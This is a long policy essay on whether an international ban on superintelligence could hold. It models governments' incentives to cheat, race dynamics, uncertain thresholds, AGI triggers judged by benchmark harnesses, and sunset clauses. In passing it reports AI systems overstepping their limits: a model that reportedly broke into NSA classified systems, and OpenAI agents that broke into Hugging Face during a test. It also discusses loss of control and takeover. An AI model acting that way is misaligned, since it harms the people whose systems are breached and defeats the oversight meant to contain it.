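Tarassenko's objection is stronger when applied to the United States and China, which lead in AI. They have most of the experts and chips, and nobody could force either to comply. But a treaty that only slowed them down could still be useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about others, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Neither delay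 would be enough for Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last for decades.

The treaty's proponents accept that it might fail. They worry most about secret government projects in member countries and open ones in countries that refuse to join. They admit that leaders might fear a rival's secret project enough to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. New methods might also make small computing clusters dangerous with little warning. The proponents also say that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

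Even so, Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away. The draft mainly controls the training of new models, partly because existing ones didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That reason has since weakened. The AI Security Institute reported that by November 2026 companies were using AI to build their next models. If such systems learn to do the research alone, inspectors will have to watch what every copy is working on as well as what developers train. Scher and colleagues warn that this could become much more expensive, or even impossible, the longer governments wait.

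## Would states that disagree about feasibility keep the same ban?

Suppose inspectors could do everything the draft treaty asks of them. Each government would still have to decide whether cheating was worth the risk. Its answer would depend partly on two beliefs that no inspector can check: whether anyone can build superintelligence, and whether the builder could control it. Three kinds of government matter here:

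- Doubters think that probably nobody can build it.
- Confident builders think that they could build it and control it.
- Alarmed governments think that somebody could build it and might well lose control of it.

States that disagree about whether advanced AI can be built might all sign the same treaty. A government that doubts it can be built would give up very little, as most governments did when they renounced weather weapons. A government alarmed by the prospect would sign out of fear. One that is confident it could build advanced AI might sign to slow its rivals and then carry on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons.

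### What would each gain by cheating?

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let p be a government's estimate of the chance that it could build superintelligence, and c its estimate of the chance that it could then control it. W is the value of a superintelligence that obeys its owner, and L is the loss if it doesn't. Other governments detect the project with probability d and impose a penalty S. The expected gain from cheating is

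p[cW − (1 − c)L] − dS

Suppose W is 100, L is 1,000, d is 0.5 and S is 5.

| Government | Chance of building it (p) | Chance of controlling it (c) | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0.01 | 0.95 | About −2 |
| Confident builder | 0.5 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Alarmed government | 0.5 | 0.5 | About −228 |

The confident builder values a 95 per cent chance of the prize at 95 and a 5 per cent chance of disaster at −50, for a total of 45. It thinks it has an even chance of building advanced AI, so the project is worth 22.5 to it, or 20 after subtracting an expected penalty of 2.5. Only the confident builder cheats, and the alarmed government would keep the ban even if nobody was watching.

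Small differences in how governments estimate the risk can change whether they see success in building advanced AI as worth having. A government that estimates a 5 per cent risk of losing control values success at 45, while one that estimates 10 per cent values it at −10. No experiment so far can show which estimate is right.

Beliefs can also change after a government has signed. The doubter in the table is as sure of control as the confident builder, and it complies only because it expects the project to fail. One surprising laboratory result might raise its estimate of success from 1 per cent to 6 per cent, and it would then expect to gain by cheating. An alarmed government would expect to gain only if it became more than 91 per cent sure of control. But campaigners want a ban partly to give researchers time to work out how to control superintelligence. If that research went well, some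 governments would become confident before others did, and the first to feel sure would have a reason to cheat.

Better inspections alone wouldn't deter the confident builder, because with a penalty of 5 it would come out 17.5 ahead even if it was certain to be caught. At the original chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 45 to deter it. The formula may underestimate deterrence, because it assumes that a builder that is caught keeps the prize. If other governments could stop the project once they found it, a builder that was caught would lose the prize, and a detection rate above about 82 per cent would deter it even with a penalty of 5.

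The doubter causes a different problem, because it has little reason to support inspections. Suppose that, if superintelligence can be built, inspections would reduce the chance of a rival building it by ten percentage points, and that every government would count a rival's success as a loss of 1,000. Inspections are then worth 50 to an alarmed government that thinks there is a 50% chance superintelligence can be built, but only 1 to a doubter that puts the chance at 1%. A doubter might keep the ban and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which would make it easier for others to cheat.

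### What do the race models assume?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build advanced AI first. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI works safely equals the winner's level of care. If it doesn't work safely, the resulting disaster hurts everyone.

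Teams take more risks when they dislike each other more. In the model, enmity e runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it minds that as much as a disaster. If there are n teams and none of them knows anybody's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if that comes out negative. With μ and e both at 1, two teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely.

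In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if each of the two teams learns its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. They thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the model's case of complete ignorance, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route led there. That suggests that shared uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes governments more careful. But the model assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it doesn't cover a government that thinks nobody will.

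Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled a race decided partly by luck, so a lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to help a state win. When it is unclear how to make progress, extra effort helps little, and states prefer to be safe.

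The race for the atomic bomb illustrates this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American and British officials had become much surer that a bomb was possible. American spending then rose steeply, until the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944. The scientists went ahead with the first test in 1945 although Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. (Calculations had shown that this was improbable.)

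The timing fits the theory, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, so its fear of Germany grew along with its confidence that an atomic bomb could be built. Either way, the restraint of 1939 lasted no longer than the doubt about feasibility. If states support a ban on advanced AI only because they doubt such AI can be built, the ban might also last only as long as their doubt.

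Governments can also race against progress that a rival has not made. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. Openness would have helped in that case, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it can backfire. If a tiny lead is enough to win, two states that discover they are almost level will both abandon caution. Inspections might therefore reassure a government whose rival is far behind but alarm one whose rival is close.

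### Can one confident government make everyone race?

People who say that a ban is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when that is true. In their model, published by RAND, each of two countries develops AGI either carefully or fast. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A careful country racing a fast one wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either goes fast, both bear a shared risk that costs them R. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

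(0.5 − x)(A − B) > R

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 24. If both countries put R at 10, each goes fast whatever the other does. If both put it at 40, they can settle on being careful, as long as each expects the other to do the same.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risks and rewards in the same way and that one of them will certainly develop AGI, and they list both assumptions as limitations. Suppose the first assumption fails, and one country puts the shared risk R at 10 while the other puts it at 40. The less worried country goes fast. The more worried country now faces the shared risk anyway, so being careful gives it an expected 36 − 40 = −4, while going fast gives it 60 − 40 = 20. It goes fast too, and would do so however high it put R, because R is subtracted from both payoffs.

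That result is probably too bleak because, in the model, the risk is the same whether one country rushes or both do. The alarmed country would stay out if it thought joining in would add more than 24 to the loss. Still, in this model one confident country can be enough to start a race that the other dreads.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to build superintelligence isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They dispute the view that the United States must build it first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If it did, they say, a rival with nuclear weapons might attack American data centres to stop the project. Losing control of a machine that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. Whoever controlled the machine could overthrow their own government, so winning the race might end the democracy it was supposed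 to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would rather hold back, provided that the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, and does better to build if it sees a lower chance. This is why they think that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

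A state that was sure of its engineers would change one of those numbers. If it expected a payoff of 12 from building alone, it would do better to build whether or not its rival did, even if it trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is. The dangers of war and of a coup might still deter such a state, but only if it took them seriously.

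Even an alarmed government might build superintelligence if it distrusted its rival enough. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance that their own project will escape control and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't. If these leaders think being at China's mercy would be as bad as extinction, they will build. In the cheating illustration, the alarmed government would cheat if it put the chance of a rival secretly succeeding above about 46 per cent, assuming that superintelligence can be built and that cheating would get it there first. The alarmed government therefore needs inspections of every other state, even though other states don't need to inspect it for long.

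Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, claim to include doubt about feasibility. Anthony Aguirre and another of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper hasn't been through peer review. They model two states that either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause. For evenly matched states in a contest where the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results:

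- A state will pause if its rival does, as long as it thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good.
- It will pause even if its rival races when it thinks catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad.
- If uncertainty in the model doubles, those figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes attractive to many more governments.

Roussel and colleagues take the last result to show that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible favours a moratorium. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so the model measures doubt about who will win instead. A pause in the model also ends with one of the states building superintelligence safely, which makes it closer to careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues leave differences of belief between governments to future work. The result about uncertainty still agrees with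 the others. Governments cut fewer corners when they can't tell whether doing so will help them win.

### What if nobody knows where the danger starts?

Climate researchers have run experiments on a similar problem. Each player in a group gets some money and can spend part of it on cutting imaginary emissions. If the group doesn't spend enough in total, it crosses a threshold and everyone loses money. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) varied what players knew about the threshold and the loss. When players knew where the threshold was, they were almost certain to avoid it, and uncertainty about how much they would lose by crossing it made little difference. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation broke down.

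To see why, suppose ten countries will each lose 50 unless their combined effort reaches 100. Each contributes 10, because a country that contributed nothing would save 10 but lose 50. Now suppose the required effort is equally likely to be any amount from 50 to 150. One more unit of effort reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, so a country that contributes it gives up 1 and gains only 0.5. Every country therefore cuts back, although the extra unit would have been worth 5 to the ten of them together. Doubt about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. If the loss might be 30 or 70, a country that knew the required effort would still give up 10 to avoid it.

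A little uncertainty does not undermine cooperation. If the required effort lay between 90 and 110, each unit would reduce the risk by five percentage points and be worth 2.5 to the country that made it, so everyone would keep contributing. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the range exceeds 50. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line in a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and their players' behaviour changed sharply around it.

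Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the threshold for catastrophe is certain and avoiding it is clearly worthwhile, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Advocates of a ban on superintelligence hope that fear of the technology will likewise make governments keep their word. Yet the researchers who drafted the treaty admit that they don't know how much training is dangerous. A government that used twice the compute allowed under the treaty's ceiling could tell itself that the real danger was much further off, and it might be right. The ceiling is a clear limit, but exceeding it doesn't automatically bring disaster, so inspectors and penalties have to enforce it.

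The experiments are only a rough guide. Emissions add up across countries, so one country can hope that others will make its share of the cuts. Superintelligence might take only one project to build, and other countries' restraint couldn't make up for that project. Each capable government therefore has a stronger reason to hold back if it believes in the danger. But a confident builder expects an enormous prize, while a player in the experiments who refuses to contribute only saves some money.

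The experimenters also told their players that the threshold existed, an assurance that doubters don't have. According to a later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than those who face none. Doubters probably behave more like the players who face no threshold. They might readily sign a ban, but in these experiments players who didn't know the threshold's location pledged less than they had proposed, and then gave less than they had pledged.

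### Would every government agree if it understood?

Many campaigners think these difficulties would disappear if leaders knew the facts. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* answers its title question with "Not if they understand the threat". The page accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think anyone who expects a country to break the treaty is imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Those are the odds that a builder confident of controlling the AI would give. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless government might take that gamble, but they say the odds are wrong because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence.

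Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, made a similar claim in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wrote that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower every government's security forces. He also conceded that most policymakers don't take the danger seriously.

This is sound as a conditional claim. If c is close to zero, the formula gives every government a large loss from cheating, and the ban needs little enforcement. But "understand" here means accepting that nobody can control superintelligence, which experts dispute. Hinton and LeCun understand neural networks about as well as anyone, yet they disagree about where the technology is going, so more briefings wouldn't necessarily bring governments to the same view.

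Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win. This suggests that leaders avoid obvious suicide. It offers less reassurance about a ban on superintelligence, because North Korea did build its weapons, and the ban has to stop people from building superintelligence at all.

American leaders have mostly talked like confident builders. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future of AI. Trump said much the same in his speech to the UN in September 2026. Miotti writes that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. By Miotti's account, the administration responded with voluntary reviews of new models,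 and later with export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's. Those responses fit a government that worries more about how other people might use AI than about the AI itself.

However, officials within a government can disagree. Sriram Krishnan, while advising the White House on AI, said he didn't expect even AGI soon, although the administration wanted to win the AI race. Senator Sanders, by contrast, is very alarmed about AI. An election or a change of adviser could move the United States from one group to another while a treaty was in force.

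Chinese officials' views are harder to determine. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He was urging caution, but as someone who plans to develop AI quickly and thinks engineers can make it safe. The foreign ministry has since complained of "fearmongering". Roussel and colleagues note that the chief executive of Alibaba, a large Chinese technology company, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. None of this shows what China's leaders believe in private. They might hide alarm to avoid looking weak, or play down the idea of superintelligence while secretly building it.

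Official positions can shift quickly. In January 2026 a British minister was still pointing to the debate about whether superintelligence was achievable, but by late November Burnham was warning about AI that builds better AI. The government had moved from something like doubt towards alarm, though it still didn't want a ban.

The statements therefore support Miotti's concession better than his claim. Advocates are right that governments disagree about the danger at least as much as about their interests, and the British case shows that opinions can move in the advocates' direction. But none of these leaders has suggested that control is hopeless, and on the illustrative numbers, a government needs to be only slightly more than 91 per cent confident of control to be tempted by the prize.

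Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the threat of force could deter governments that stay unconvinced. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that their lives depended on stopping superintelligence, and made it clear that they would use force, a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't test them. That seems right for a small country, since an attack would raise S in the formula far above 45. The threat doesn't help if the confident builder is the United States or China, because the coalition would then have lost one of its two most important members.

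Rewards might work better than threats on a country that strong. *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency) describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because a country that cheats stops receiving the discoveries. For a country confident that it could build advanced AI, that loss would add to the penalty for cheating. In the illustration, the discoveries would have to be worth about 40, on top of the existing penalty of 5, to deter it. The leading country would also have to keep sharing them with its main rival for as long as the ban lasted.

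## When should such a ban begin and end?

If legislators wait to ban superintelligence until they know it can be built, somebody may already have built it. The British academic David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that control is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

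The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written with the help of more than 100 experts, describes a similar problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments may adopt ineffective measures if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait.

Both problems are worse for superintelligence. The royal commission misjudged the effects of cars even though cars already existed, and superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Collingridge thought late control was expensive, while campaigners for a ban think late control of superintelligence might be impossible. Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm, governments have to control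 every use of it as well as the training of new systems. By then, more chips will also have spread around the world, and governments may have built large secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. That applies to a ban as well as to a technology, because a ban can also outlast the reasons for it.

### Four ways to begin

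| Design | What starts it | What ends it | If superintelligence is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate permanent ban | The law comes into force | A new law | The ban itself costs little, but any limits on precursors go on costing |
| Pause until a regulator exists | The law comes into force | The regulator has staff and rules | The pause ends anyway |
| Staged agreement | Governments agree to each step | Researchers solve the safety problems | Governments may never go beyond the cheap early steps |
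| Ban with a trigger | A system reaches a measured level of ability | Whatever the drafters choose | The ban never starts, unless the test measures something else |

The American bill combines the first two designs. A later Congress could repeal its "permanent" ban, but repeal can be slow to come. Henry IV's ban on making gold lasted 285 years. Repealing the American ban would need majorities in both houses and normally the president's signature, so a determined minority could keep it in force long after most people had stopped supporting it.

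The pause in the bill would last until the new department was running and, as Sanders and Casar put it, had "clear rules and model review processes". Meeting this condition doesn't require settling whether anyone can build superintelligence, so the pause could end as planned even if scientists still disagreed. But the timing would depend on politics. AI companies would want the department to start work quickly, with lenient rules, while senators who liked the pause could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's head.

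Another 2026 bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress couldn't agree on such a law, the halt would stay in place.

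Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign their treaty tomorrow, so they sketch six stages that could lead to it and beyond:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on things like power grids and hospitals, and start keeping track of chips.
2. They tell each other confidentially, once a year, about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs.
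3. They negotiate the limits on training and research, and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty comes into force.
5. Researchers use the time to work on controlling superintelligence, and governments on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Somebody builds superintelligence safely.

They call this a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. It suits governments that disagree about whether superintelligence can be built, because a government that thinks it can't be could still want to know how many chips its rival has. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to hold in September would fit into the first stage.

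The obvious weakness of moving in stages is that it may be too slow. American and Soviet negotiators took about two and a half years to agree on the ABM Treaty, from November 1969 to May 1972. If AI training became three times more efficient each year, a training run at the end of such talks would achieve as much as one nearly 16 times larger at the start. Scher and colleagues set no dates for the stages and no event that would force governments to move from one to the next, so a government could stay at the second stage indefinitely while claiming to make progress.

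### Who would certify a trigger?

Sceptics could accept a ban that starts only when AI reaches some measured level of ability, because they expect the ban never to start. But somebody would have to decide whether a system had reached that level, and two companies have already tried to write a contract that depended on such a decision.

OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract worth billions. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a 2024 report that the companies had privately agreed OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about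 $100 billion. An accountant could apply that test, but a company could have a superintelligent system and make no money from it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have an independent panel of experts verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), if the panel confirmed the claim, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. The announcement did not name the panel's members or a test for them to apply.

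The panel never had to decide anything. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, under which OpenAI would pay a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement didn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause had ended. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. He now called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

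The contract was an easier case than a ban would be. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so each had a reason to bring the panel its best evidence. Only OpenAI could start the process, which was reasonable because it had an incentive to. Under a ban, no developer would declare that its own system had reached the trigger.

The launch of Astra, where Brockman made his remark, also showed how hard a panel's job would have been. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI system works out what to do in simple games it has never seen, without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, gave Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

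The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness used features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and compressed the history of long games instead of discarding it.

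Suppose a law had started the ban once a model scored 50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at "medium" reasoning effort and 54.8 per cent at "high", so only the "high" result would have started the ban. With the other harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning switched off.

Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize wants a fair comparison between companies and believes that a true AGI should manage with the basic interface. OpenAI argues in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a model without its memory has to work out the game again at every move, which isn't how customers use it. For a ban, OpenAI's argument is better, because the danger depends on what a system can do when its owner sets it up well. A company that wanted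 to avoid a ban would presumably make the opposite argument, and could get a low score without cheating by asking for the Standard harness.

Even testing a model with the best available harness doesn't show that it will stay below a ban's trigger, because somebody may build a better harness later. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent until the chip maker Nvidia built a harness with which it cleared every level. A customer's harness could therefore take a released model past a trigger without any further training.

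A trigger also gives little warning if abilities jump. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness, so a trigger set at 50 per cent would have been met only after OpenAI had trained Astra. On a broader index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra and Sol scored the same, so a panel that relied on that index would have seen no progress.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are far simpler than the real world. No government has the job of deciding whether a model is AGI. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

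A workable trigger would probably have to be a low, crude threshold, with several testers and a rule that a score above it from any one of them was enough. Crossing it would start a pause and an investigation, but would not prove that AGI had arrived. A low threshold would cause false alarms, though, and after two or three, legislators would be under pressure to raise it.

### Promises to stop later

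Several AI companies have promised to stop if their systems become too dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes these promises in support of the American bill and complains that none of the companies has done much to keep them.

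In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition is defensible, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But Anthropic also knew about its competitors in 2023, when dangerous systems seemed far away and the promise demanded little of it. Keeping the promise became harder as those systems came closer.

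The parties to the Microsoft contract also removed the trigger before anything reached it. The two cases suggest that a trigger set in advance does little if the people it binds can rewrite it. They don't show that companies will never stop, and Anthropic has since said that it will delay pretraining its next model. A law is harder to change than a company policy, but legislators would also be tempted to rewrite it when a valuable technology was almost within reach and a rival country was close behind.

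### Until somebody proves it safe

Dean Ball's main objection to the *Statement on Superintelligence* is about how the ban would end. In the debate that Shapira published, he argued that waiting for scientists to agree that the work was safe would lead somewhere the signatories wouldn't like:

1. Researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. They have to build at least large parts of it and test them under constraints.
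2. A ban would forbid this to everyone except a specially authorised group.
3. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and might be "a global governmental cartel of some kind".
4. Such a monopoly could itself be dangerous.

Several people replied to an earlier version of this argument online, and Mowshowitz collected the exchange. The blogger Scott Alexander defended signing a statement of intent before anyone had a detailed plan, because people first need to know how many others share their concern. He also disputed Ball's picture of how a ban would work, and asked why even a ban like that would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

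Tegmark's analogy with child labour works for starting a ban on advanced AI but not for ending one because, unlike with AI, nobody needed to run experiments to find out when child labour would become acceptable.

Another participant said that governments ban unsafe technologies all the time without creating a central power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz thinks nobody will ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that the aim should be to make the risk acceptably low. That is closer to what the signatories asked for, since they wrote of "broad scientific consensus" and only Ball spoke of proof. Their wording is also vague, because the statement doesn't specify what percentage would count as a consensus. In the AAAI survey, 76 per cent of the AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, yet few people treated the matter as closed.

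Tegmark's proposal for a regulator like the one for medicines is a better answer to the charge of monopoly. Drug companies make a drug before anyone knows it's safe, and they test it on a few people before many. Dozens of companies can do this at once. But unlike a drug, an AI system can act outside its trial, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If each trial of a very powerful system could cause a catastrophe, a regulator would want as few trials as possible, in as few places as possible, which would bring the proposal closer to Ball's authorised group.

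Scher and colleagues more or less accept this. Their possible conditions for lifting the ban include a research field with a years-long record of solving AI control problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and "a globally-monitored AI development project". They also expect the hardest control problems to appear only in very advanced systems. If so, Ball is right that researchers can't learn everything they need from weak systems.

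But they draw the opposite conclusion about power. They think that without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people would control it. A project under international supervision would at least have somebody watching it. Ball can reply that several competing companies would check one another, but that assumes none of them gets far ahead. His argument is strong against a ban whose supporters haven't thought about its last stage, but it is a weaker reason to prefer no ban, because the race could also end in a monopoly.

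### If the sceptics are right

The *Statement on Superintelligence* and the draft treaty set conditions for lifting the ban, all of which assume that superintelligence is possible. If it isn't, scientists may never agree on how to build it safely, and the ban could last forever.

Time alone won't help the sceptics, because a ban that works also prevents the evidence that it was unnecessary. Suppose people start by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence is possible, and that if it is, ten years of open effort would have an even chance of producing it. (These numbers are invented.) If ten years pass without success, the chance that it's possible falls to

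(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent

Now suppose a ban reduces the chance of success in those ten years from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. If nobody succeeds, the estimate falls only to about 49 per cent. Both sides would have learned little, so supporters could still say the ban prevented success, and opponents could still say advanced AI can't be built.

Under the draft treaty, an international technical body could still gather some evidence by testing the models that developers trained within the limits and measuring how ability grows with the amount of training. If models trained with a hundred times more computing hardly improved, that would support sceptics like LeCun, and the body could recommend a higher ceiling. But it wouldn't show that every other method would fail. The draft also restricts research on new methods, so the people best placed to test them would break the treaty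 by doing so.

Governments could act on such evidence only if the treaty's rules let them. The draft treaty has no end date. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but an amendment would need a consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues chose the consensus rule to prevent governments from weakening the treaty under short-term pressure. But if one of the two countries became convinced that superintelligence could not be built, the other could still keep the limits in place, perhaps because they hurt its rival. The unconvinced country could then only leave the treaty, after giving up its large chip clusters.

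### Bans that expire

An expiry date reverses the burden. Instead of lasting until governments agree to end it, the ban ends unless they agree to renew it.

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of similar nature", for five years. Delegates had first considered a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded them to limit it. Balloons drifted with the wind and couldn't hit a chosen target, so governments would lose little by giving them up. But he thought a better flying machine might one day strike accurately, spare bystanders and shorten wars, and he didn't want to permanently forbid a weapon that nobody had seen yet.

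The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the declaration had expired by 1905. Governments renewed it when they met again in 1907, but France, Germany, Russia, Japan and Italy did not join. An Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in November 1911.

The five-year term gave governments what Crozier had wanted, a chance to think again when they knew more. They learned that flying machines might be useful, and several of the powers with the best prospects of building them declined to renew the ban. A government that had just discovered how to build superintelligence would be equally tempted to let a ban lapse. Still, having no end date might not have saved the Hague ban. The same conference banned projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas, with no time limit, and armies were using gas on a large scale by 1915.

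The 1907 declaration was to last until the end of the third peace conference, rather than for a fixed number of years. The First World War broke out, and governments never held the conference. The declaration is formally still in force for the countries that joined it, including Britain and the United States, though both have since dropped millions of tons of bombs. Anyone drafting a ban that lasts until scientists reach a consensus should consider what happens if scientists never agree.

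The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more successful model. Its members agreed to meet 25 years after it came into force to decide whether to continue it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they made it permanent. By then they had a long record to judge, and most of them had no bomb and didn't want their neighbours to get one.

If a ban ended on a fixed date, AI developers could spend its last years collecting chips and planning enormous training runs, then start them the day it expired. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year ban, the stock would be 32 times as large at the end as at the start. Loosening the limits in steps would avoid such a jump.

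The parts of a ban could have different end dates. A ban on superintelligence itself, under a definition like section 3 of the British draft, could be permanent because it would do almost no harm if the sceptics are right. Limits on compute, on skills such as hacking and on research would do harm without any benefit in that case, so they could lapse after, say, five years unless legislators renewed them after reviewing the latest evidence. Campaigners would then have a reason to keep gathering evidence of danger, and sceptics would have a date when the limits might end. But companies could lobby against renewal every five years, and would need to succeed only once to end the limits.
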